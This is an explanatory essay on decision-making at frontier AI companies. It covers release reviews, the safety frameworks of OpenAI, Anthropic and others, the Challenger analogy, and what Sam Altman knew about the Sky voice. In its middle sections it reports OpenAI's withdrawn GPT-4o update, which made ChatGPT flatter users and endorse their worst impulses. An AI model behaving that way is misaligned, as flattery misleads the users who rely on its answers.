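# Who decides inside frontier AI companies, and what their chief executives know about product decisions

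## Who decides what inside an AI company, and how a chief executive can fail to know

A frontier AI company trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them, usually through a chatbot. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, xAI makes Grok, and Meta offers an assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Staff at these companies constantly decide how the products should behave, including which voice an assistant uses, how warmly it answers, what it refuses, and whether users learn of a restriction. Most of these choices matter little. A sensitive product decision is one that could seriously harm users, other people or the company's credibility, whether or not any rule requires a senior person to approve it.

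When such a decision goes wrong, reporters, courts and legislators usually turn to the chief executive, who may say he or she did not know. At a company with thousands of employees, that can easily be true, but it is also convenient to say. Judging the answer requires some knowledge of who decides what and how information reaches the chief executive.

### The people and their titles

The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and oversees the company without running it. Directors know mainly what managers tell them. The chief executive sets priorities, chooses the other senior managers and settles the disputes they cannot resolve among themselves. A chief technology officer is responsible for building the systems and keeping them running. A chief scientist or chief research officer decides which models to train and by what methods. Further down, a product manager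 is responsible for what one product or feature should do, who will build it and when it should be released. A policy team writes the rules on what a model may say or help with, though in many firms "policy" also means the people who deal with governments. Safety staff test models and advise on whether a release is acceptable.

Each decision should have a decision owner from this list, meaning the named person who has authority to make it and answers for it. Escalation means passing a concern or decision up to someone with more authority.

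Job titles are a poor guide to who is responsible for what. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, but Fidji Simo joined in 2025 as "CEO of applications", a title later changed to "CEO of AGI deployment" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). The company also had a chief technology officer for business applications alone, according to *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路*, from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026). The title of president also covers different roles. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used to be its chief technology officer, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and he took over the ChatGPT business when Simo left in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei,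 chairs the board, while Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public. Under the same filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, generally elects and removes the directors who will form a majority of the board.

Safety staff also move within the organization. In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). So in any particular case, it is useful to establish who had authority over the decision on the date it was made.

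### From proposal to users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public description of how a change reaches users. The company published it after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. Although OpenAI was describing itself after an embarrassment, the account is specific.

A change starts as an idea with an aim, such as making better use of stored information about a user. Staff can then carry it out by configuration or by post-training, the stage that turns a general text-predicting model into an assistant. In post-training, engineers first train the model on a broad set of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might track whether answers are correct, another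 whether users like them. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's final behaviour. Teams test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one updated model.

Configuration means changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation), a filter or a setting, without changing the model itself. This can be very quick. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the effects of the flattering update, whereas restoring the previous model took around 24 hours.

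A new model version then goes through release review, the checks and approvals it must pass before people can use it. As OpenAI described its practice in May 2025, the checks included:

- offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality;
- spot checks, informally "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels;
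- safety evaluations that could block a launch, mostly concerned with harm by malicious users;
- for models that might be at the frontier, tests for severe risks such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

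OpenAI also tracked false statements and deception, but it used those results more to follow overall progress than to stop a particular release. For big launches, it published a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

After the tests, someone decides whether to launch the model. OpenAI wrote "we decided to launch the model" about the update it later withdrew, without naming who was responsible for the decision. After launch, staff monitor usage and complaints, and can reverse the change.

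A senior executive probably hears about a product change when it needs serious money or a change of priorities, when a blocking test fails or a reviewer objects strongly enough to escalate, when the launch is big enough to announce, and when something breaks afterwards. This is inferred from the sequence of decisions, and companies' written approval rules differ. But if it is roughly right, an update that staff consider minor and that passes its tests can reach the public without a senior executive hearing about it until something breaks. OpenAI did not announce the flattering update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

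### Why behaviour is hard to supervise

An executive can't inspect a model's behaviour in one place, as they could a new button, because it is spread over every conversation that anyone might have with the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that one default personality could not suit them all. Most of them still get the same default, so a slight shift in a reward signal changes the product for everybody at once.

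The changes also come often. In the year after OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024, it released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness, each with many adjustments. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model flatter users, a fault that no reviewer of a single adjustment would have found.

Even people who work on models for a living struggle to say what is wrong with one. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, observed that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to identify what is off about them. An accurate one-page briefing on the April 2025 update could have reported several useful improvements, good scores on the offline tests, and trial users who liked it. A chief executive who read it carefully would still not have learned that ChatGPT was about to start endorsing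 people's worst impulses.

### What the Challenger launch showed about reviews

The best-known study of how this happens is of the space shuttle Challenger, launched on January 28, 1986. In the hours before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, warned that cold could affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, and advised against flying below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Columbia Magazine).

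The sociologist Diane Vaughan worked through a collection of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents and concluded that the Challenger disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. Managers had followed NASA's rules, she found, whereas the accepted explanation was that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule and had hidden the danger from their superiors. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, a 1998 article that summarises her longer study, partly attributes the disaster to what she called structural secrecy, the way an organisation's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing what goes on in other parts of it. Divided labour, distance and specialist language all do this without anyone hiding anything. So do some remedies. Rules that send more documents to more people result in more documents going unread, and executive summaries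 leave things out to get the main points across.

NASA had built a review to counter this, with several layers of critics whose job was to attack the engineers' analyses, but it failed. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so reviewers relied on briefings from the group that worked on each one and could challenge only what that group presented. When the booster group found damage after a flight, it analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and defended that judgement with figures, and each level above affirmed it. On the eve of the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's side went off the line to confer, and its administrators reversed the engineers' advice. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere had expected the launch to be stopped.

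Vaughan's verdict of honest mistake seems to fit NASA's upper levels better than Thiokol's managers, who had heard the objection in person. But the upper levels are the relevant comparison for what a chief executive can fail to know. NASA's review was older, more adversarial and more formal than anything OpenAI described for an ordinary ChatGPT update, and it still passed upward the conclusions of the people under review. Vaughan also argued that NASA's culture gave numbers more weight than the hunches of those nearest the hardware, which is a closer parallel to OpenAI. Before the April 2025 launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and the company went with the favourable user data.

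### Five things "I didn't know" can mean

An executive can know or not know about a decision in at least five ways, and each leaves different evidence. Outsiders tend to sort executives only into those who knew and those who did not.

| Situation | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated | The executive gave someone else authority over this kind of decision and did not expect to hear about each one. | A written delegation or job description that predates the decision; earlier decisions of the same kind that the delegate made alone. |
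| Never told | The decision owner did not escalate, and no report arrived by another route. | Nothing in the executive's messages, calendar, briefing papers or meeting minutes; testimony from staff that they kept the matter at their own level. |
| Told something false | Someone gave the executive a wrong account, by mistake or on purpose, and the executive relied on it. | The message or briefing itself, set beside what its writer knew that day. |
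| Received it without taking it in | The information arrived, perhaps in a document the executive signed, but he or she did not read or grasp it. | A signature, an attendance list or a delivered message, together with later conduct that makes little sense for someone who had understood. |
| Knew and later denied it | The executive understood at the time and afterwards said otherwise. | A reply, question or instruction from the executive at the time that only makes sense if he or she understood, set against the denial. |

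These can overlap. Often a chief executive delegates a decision and is then never told about it, and a subordinate who misinforms the chief executive may be repeating in good faith what someone else said.

All of this evidence is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Showing that an executive was "never told" something means proving a negative. That proof is only as good as the records are complete, and people discuss sensitive matters in unrecorded conversations. Minutes cover what a meeting formally dealt with, and someone who works for the participants usually writes them. A signature shows that the executive received a document, not that they read it. The hardest distinction to draw is between receiving information and knowing it, and a written reply from the executive is the evidence most likely to settle it. Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but they often testify years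 later and with a stake in the result. A company's public statement about what its chief executive knew carries no such penalty by default, and in many cases outsiders get no other evidence.

### Who answers for it

Even when the records are good and everyone's part is clear, it may be unclear whom to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He thought the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to take people individually and ask whether what they did, or failed to do, helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson was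 writing about government, but he later applied the same reasoning to companies, including the oil firms behind the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill.

A chief executive who "takes responsibility" does not solve the problem. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes this as a familiar ritual, after which the leader typically suffers little, at least in politics, and the search for others involved often stops.

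Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Ignorance is deliberate when, for example, someone arranges not to hear a thing in order to be able to deny it. The excuse also fails if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because staff had strong reasons to finish quickly, even if he or she could not have foreseen the particular act of a particular subordinate. The law has a similar test.

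On Thompson's standard, it isn't enough to establish that nobody told the chief executive. No executive can predict which small update will turn out badly, but any executive can know that the company sends such updates to hundreds of millions of people every few months, and can ask who decides which ones to report to the chief executive.

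## What the companies' published rules say about who approves a release

The leading AI companies each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on testing for and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. It typically also describes how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies began publishing the frameworks voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union now refer to them.

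OpenAI and Anthropic give each step of the decision to a particular person or group:

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company | Staff experts, who draft a Risk Report that colleagues then criticise |
| Decides | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
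| Can hold a release back | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose |
| Hears about the decision | The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees such decisions | The board and the Trust, promptly after approval |

### OpenAI: a group that advises, leaders who decide, a committee that can delay

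OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the main rulebook, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and the more severe Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development, even if no one plans to release it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from two reports, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards. It judges how much risk remains and advises company leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group cannot stop a release by itself. Its members are OpenAI managers, so they are advising the people they work for. If the group puts its advice in writing, a rejected recommendation would be good evidence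 of what leadership knew. But "leadership" can mean different people on different dates, because OpenAI changed its reporting lines more than once in 2025 and 2026.

Above leadership is the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024. (In 2022 and 2023, major releases were supposed to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft.) OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes the committee's strongest power, which is to oversee major model releases and delay one until the committee's safety concerns are resolved. This is weaker than a right of approval, which would ensure that the directors heard about every release needing their consent. To delay a release, they have to learn of a problem before launch, and what they learn comes largely from the managers whose decision they would be delaying. Someone below the committee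 also has to judge which releases are "major".

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the California and European requirements. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The new document is useful mainly because it requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what might make that judgement wrong, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. It is vaguer about approval, stating that a model within acceptable limits "may be approved" for continued development and internal use without naming an approver at that point. For deployment governance, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

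OpenAI is much more precise about who may propose changes to the document: the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee these risks for European purposes.

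The directors of OpenAI's commercial company also work under an unusual restriction. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), is that the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. On that reading, a director may not weigh a launch's expected revenue against a safety concern. The restriction applies only to decisions that reach the directors, and it does not require anyone to bring a decision to them.

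### Anthropic: two people sign

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers what the company's models can do, what safeguards they have, and whether their benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft it, colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

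The directors and trustees ordinarily learn of a decision after two people have made it. However, if a major role in a decision to go ahead is played by what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its own models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The rule is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure would find this argument persuasive. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who see the report first, presumably judge whether the argument played a major role, and so whether the rule applies.

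An Anthropic chief executive could hardly say that nobody told him about something the Risk Report covers, though he could still have approved a long document without taking in some part of it. Risk Reports do not accompany every release. Between them, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis only in certain cases, such as when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions, so a lesser release could go through on that officer's approval without the chief executive studying it.

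The policy also creates routes around the two signatories:

- At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal cuts. Until July 2026 all of them got the full report. Anthropic narrowed the circle because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing.
- Staff can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients.
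- The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including the unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.
- About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures. It does not judge whether the resulting decisions were good.

The second and third of these probably matter most to a chief executive who wants to stay informed, because they do not depend on the decision owner volunteering the information. However, they cover only breaches of this policy.

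### The Long-Term Benefit Trust's actual powers

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the Trust as a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its main power is over who sits on the board. Its powers over safety decisions are narrower and newer. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy, version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the right to approve the reviewers. Its only other formal role in releases is its vote in marginal-risk cases. The board must approve changes to the policy, but it only has to consult the Trust.

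Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, also hold power through a company they organised. Under the terms in Anthropic's share-sale filing of October 2026, that company has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The second judgement fits the release rules well, because the trustees' power to change who oversees the chief executive is serious but slow, and badly suited to stopping a particular launch at short notice.

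### What version 3 changed

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, after more than two years under earlier versions. Those versions committed the company to safeguards that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In version 3, Anthropic separates what it expects to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

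Anthropic's rules still include some promises to delay. If the company has developed, or is about to develop, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions before going ahead. Both promises depend on judgements about rivals that outsiders would struggle to check.

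*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, with a note that the views were not Anthropic's, said some people would be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". It also said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That point is fair, but it also means that a promise in the new policy lasts only until the board agrees to change it.

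The Risk Reports partly make up for this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, observed that they go further than system cards because they assess overall risk and give the company's reasons for continuing. Anthropic can now state publicly that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still go ahead. Version 3 removed a rule that could have stopped the people in charge automatically, and now requires them to explain their decisions in writing to directors, trustees and a few hundred employees. Whether this is safer depends on what those readers do with the reports, but the reports will be more useful than the old rule to anyone asking later what the chief executive knew.

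The policy also went through five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes were minor, but more significant ones gave the Trust new powers and reduced the number of full readers. Anyone judging a particular release needs the version that was in force when it was released.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026 and covers severe risks from its models' most powerful capabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) described the approval step for an earlier version. When a model reaches a capability level that could make it dangerous in the wrong hands, staff prepare a safety case, which argues that safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. "The appropriate corporate governance body" must review the safety case before general release, but that wording doesn't tell outsiders who conducts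 the review. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, which an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called "thin". The review was favorable overall, particularly about the higher security standard, but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI systems. Meta says the framework complements its work on other kinds of risk.

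The most useful evidence on xAI, and on who is in charge at Meta, comes from a comparison of all twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that only Anthropic described in detail a dedicated executive responsible for risk, its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role without describing it. By elimination, the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received no credit on this point.

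### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, developed 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers scored each company's framework against every criterion, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

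The overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already found somewhere among the twelve would have scored 54%. Three results bear directly on who decides and who finds out:

- The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and the three companies with a vaguer role scored 25% each.
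- Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal audit, a unit independent of management that checks whether controls work and reports to the board.
- For important steps such as pausing development, most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

Of the three, internal audit probably matters most for what directors and a chief executive can learn, because everyone else in the chain reports on work that they or their colleagues are responsible for. An internal auditor can find that nobody ran a required test and tell the directors, even if the manager who skipped it says nothing.

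Stelling and colleagues allowed that low scores may be natural in such a young field. That explanation is less convincing for governance, because companies have long had risk officers and auditors, while nobody has decades of experience in measuring whether a model might escape control. Governance also had the widest gap between the median framework, which scored 20%, and the best available practice, which scored 75%.

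The scores describe documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. In one small example, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Stelling and colleagues listed this possible gap between documents and practice among their limitations. They also noted that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scores predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

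### What falls outside the rules

All of these approval steps apply only when a decision involves a severe risk, and the threshold for severity is high. OpenAI's 2026 framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's policy covers harms on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

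Under these frameworks, a new voice for an assistant may need no senior approval, because it does not help anyone build a weapon. The same is true of a rule about what a chatbot may discuss with users, unless the rule covers a subject such as pathogens or hacking.

A change in a model's tone comes closer to falling under OpenAI's framework, which has a category called harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines the category as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations and election interference, so a model that flatters people into bad decisions probably doesn't fit. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. Even if flattery counted, the framework would mostly leave OpenAI to find it once users had the model.

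Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe any restrictions the company adds for safety and discuss how effective they are, so the chief executive may well approve a document that mentions one. But the policy does not cover whether users should know about the restriction.

Companies have unpublished internal approval rules, and a product chief may well have to approve a new voice. Outsiders cannot tell from the frameworks whether that happens, who the decision owner is, or when the chief executive would hear about it.

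### A delay announced by the chief executive

Deciding whether to train a model at all is different from deciding whether to release it, as Anthropic showed in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive argued that AI companies needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", though he thought stopping development was neither feasible nor desirable. He announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files that make up the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the key paragraph, in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when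 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has stated that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. Critics of version 3 worry about the discretion it gives Anthropic, but that discretion also allowed this delay. A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz had read the share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators.

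The announcement is about as good as a public statement gets as evidence that Amodei knew about the delay. He put his name to the decision, gave the reasons and accepted the drawbacks in public, so he could not later say he had not known about it. His phrase "we recently decided" does not show who proposed the delay or whether the board voted on it. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. He said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models, though someone at Anthropic will have to decide which models meet that description.

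## OpenAI's Sky voice and exit agreements, 2023–2024

Within a few days in May 2024, OpenAI got into serious trouble over a chatbot voice and its employee exit agreements, neither of which frontier safety frameworks cover. The actress Scarlett Johansson complained that ChatGPT's Sky voice resembled hers, and a reporter found that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned. In both disputes, people asked what Sam Altman had known. The evidence is better than usual because OpenAI showed its casting records to a newspaper and former employees leaked their exit papers.

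### Casting, launch and withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the call for voice actors went out on May 10, 2023, and brought in more than 400 submissions in under a week. Outside casting directors picked 14 actors, then presented a shorter list of favourites to OpenAI, where an internal team chose five voices: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July, and OpenAI added the voices to ChatGPT on September 25.

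Two weeks before that launch, on September 11, Altman spoke with Johansson and her team about her becoming a sixth voice. In the 2013 film *Her*, Johansson had voiced an AI assistant that a lonely man falls in love with. Altman called it his favourite film at about the same time, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that’s totally ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’*. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024), Johansson said Altman had told her that her voice would comfort people and could bridge the gap between technology companies and creative workers. She declined a week later.

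Listeners noticed the likeness as soon as the voices came out. A Washington Post article from that time, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), described Sky as sounding "somewhat similar" to Johansson and mentioned the film. OpenAI kept the voice in ChatGPT for the next eight months.

On May 10, 2024, Altman contacted Johansson's team again, said OpenAI was about to launch GPT-4o, and asked whether she might reconsider. On May 13 OpenAI demonstrated the model, which could hold a natural spoken conversation, and Altman posted the word "her" on X. By Johansson's account, reported by Good Morning America, he contacted her agent two days before the demonstration (three by OpenAI's dates), and OpenAI released the system before they could talk. Her lawyers wrote two letters asking exactly how the company had created Sky. OpenAI paused the voice on May 19. The company said it did so out of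 respect for her concerns, while Johansson said it acted "reluctantly".

OpenAI published its account of the casting the same day. The first version left out Altman's original approach to Johansson, which OpenAI added on May 22, two days after she made it public. Anyone relying on the first version would have concluded that the casting team alone handled Sky, and would have had no reason to ask about the chief executive.

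### What the casting records show

*OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (The Washington Post, May 22, 2024) is the best evidence on how OpenAI chose the voice. It draws on interviews with several people involved in the process and on documents that OpenAI provided. The casting flier asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging and charismatic voices. It did not ask for anyone who sounded like Johansson, and OpenAI hired the actress behind Sky months before Altman first approached Johansson.

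The actress's agent, who spoke anonymously to protect her client, said the actress had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The reporters also listened to short recordings of the actress's first voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. This is strong evidence against the theory, then spreading on social media, that OpenAI had built the voice from recordings of Johansson.

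Sky's voice did resemble Johansson's, though. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reported that researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 professional actresses and found Johansson closer to it than 98% of the others. About a dozen could therefore have been as close or closer. Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher than Johansson, and the researchers judged her voice and Sky's similar but probably not identical. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reported another comparison that found no match.

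OpenAI used a different woman's voice, but it was similar enough to Johansson's that many people heard her in it. The records don't show whether anyone at OpenAI also noticed the resemblance when choosing Sky from the shortlist. A flier shows what the company asked for, but much less about why the people choosing liked what they heard. OpenAI also selected the documents it handed over, although the agent and the casting directors gave the Post some evidence from outside the company.

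### Jang's account of who decided

Joanne Jang led OpenAI's work on how its models behave. Before the auditions, she and a film director hired by OpenAI worked on how ChatGPT should talk to people, including how it should turn down a user who asked it to be his girlfriend. She told the Post that she "kept a tight tent" around the voices project and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, the only decision-maker, to preserve the artistic choices of the director and the casting office. She said Altman was on a world tour during much of the casting and was not intimately involved.

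Jang publicly named Murati as the person who made the decision, which companies rarely do. OpenAI's own account mentions only "an internal team", though the two accounts are consistent if the team made recommendations and Murati decided. But Jang was an OpenAI employee defending her own project to a newspaper during a public dispute, and she was not under oath. Murati could have confirmed or corrected her account. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* reports that Murati told reporters in the week of the demonstration that Sky was not meant to sound like Johansson, but that does not establish who had authority. Murati has since left OpenAI and contradicted Altman under oath, though about a safety review, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026).

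Keeping the group small also had a drawback that Jang did not mention. The fewer people who hear a voice before launch, the less likely it is that one of them will ask whether it sounds like a film star. Jang limited the group deliberately, for a respectable artistic reason, but the effect may have been much like that of the unplanned structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA. Jang had spent countless hours listening to Sky's voice actress and thought Sky sounded nothing like Johansson, apart from a shared breathiness and huskiness. She may well have been right about two voices she knew closely. People who were new to Sky heard it differently, and there may have been few of them in the group.

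### What the world tour does not explain

If everything Jang said is true, Altman did not choose Sky and may not have followed the casting at all. But by September 11 he was trying to recruit Johansson for the same product. OpenAI's sentence about their conversation describes her as a potential sixth voice "along with the other five voices, including Sky". This could mean that Altman discussed the five existing voices with her, or only that she would have joined them. Either way, he was personally dealing with ChatGPT's voices two weeks before the public heard them.

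Scarlett Johansson refused about a week before the launch. Altman then had an obvious reason to check whether any of the five voices OpenAI already had sounded like hers. Nothing published shows that he checked, that he had listened to Sky by then, or that anyone raised the likeness with him. He probably had every opportunity to notice it in September 2023, but nobody has proved that he did.

By May 2024, it is much harder to believe that Altman was unaware of the comparison with Johansson. It had been in print for eight months, and he had just asked her a second time to voice the assistant. Then he posted "her". Johansson took the post as an insinuation that the similarity was intentional. It could also have referred to the product as a whole, since the film's premise is an assistant that chats fluently and picks up on tone, regardless of who voices it. Either way, Altman had the film in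 mind on the day of the demonstration. *Saturday Night Live* soon joked about the voice, and Johansson's husband, Colin Jost, read the joke.

Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that Altman's tweet and the approaches to Johansson both counted against OpenAI. He asked why the company would contact her so close to the demonstration if it had not meant Sky to sound like her. One innocent explanation is that OpenAI wanted a star's voice for the publicity, regardless of how its other voices sounded. The company says Altman was asking about a future additional voice. He can hardly have been seeking a replacement for the demonstration, since three days is too short to record an actress and build a voice. But the timing would also make sense if Altman had noticed the resemblance and wanted Johansson's support before the launch. The published record doesn't show which explanation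 is correct.

On May 20, 2024, Altman said that Sky's voice was not Johansson's, that OpenAI never intended it to resemble hers, and that the company had cast the actress before any outreach to Johansson. He never said he was unaware of the likeness, and all three statements could be true even if he knew that people heard Johansson in Sky. The claim that he was out of the loop came from Jang and concerned the 2023 casting. By May 2024, the more sensitive decision was whether to present Sky to a large audience after Johansson had refused to take part. Neither OpenAI's account nor Jang's identifies who made that decision.

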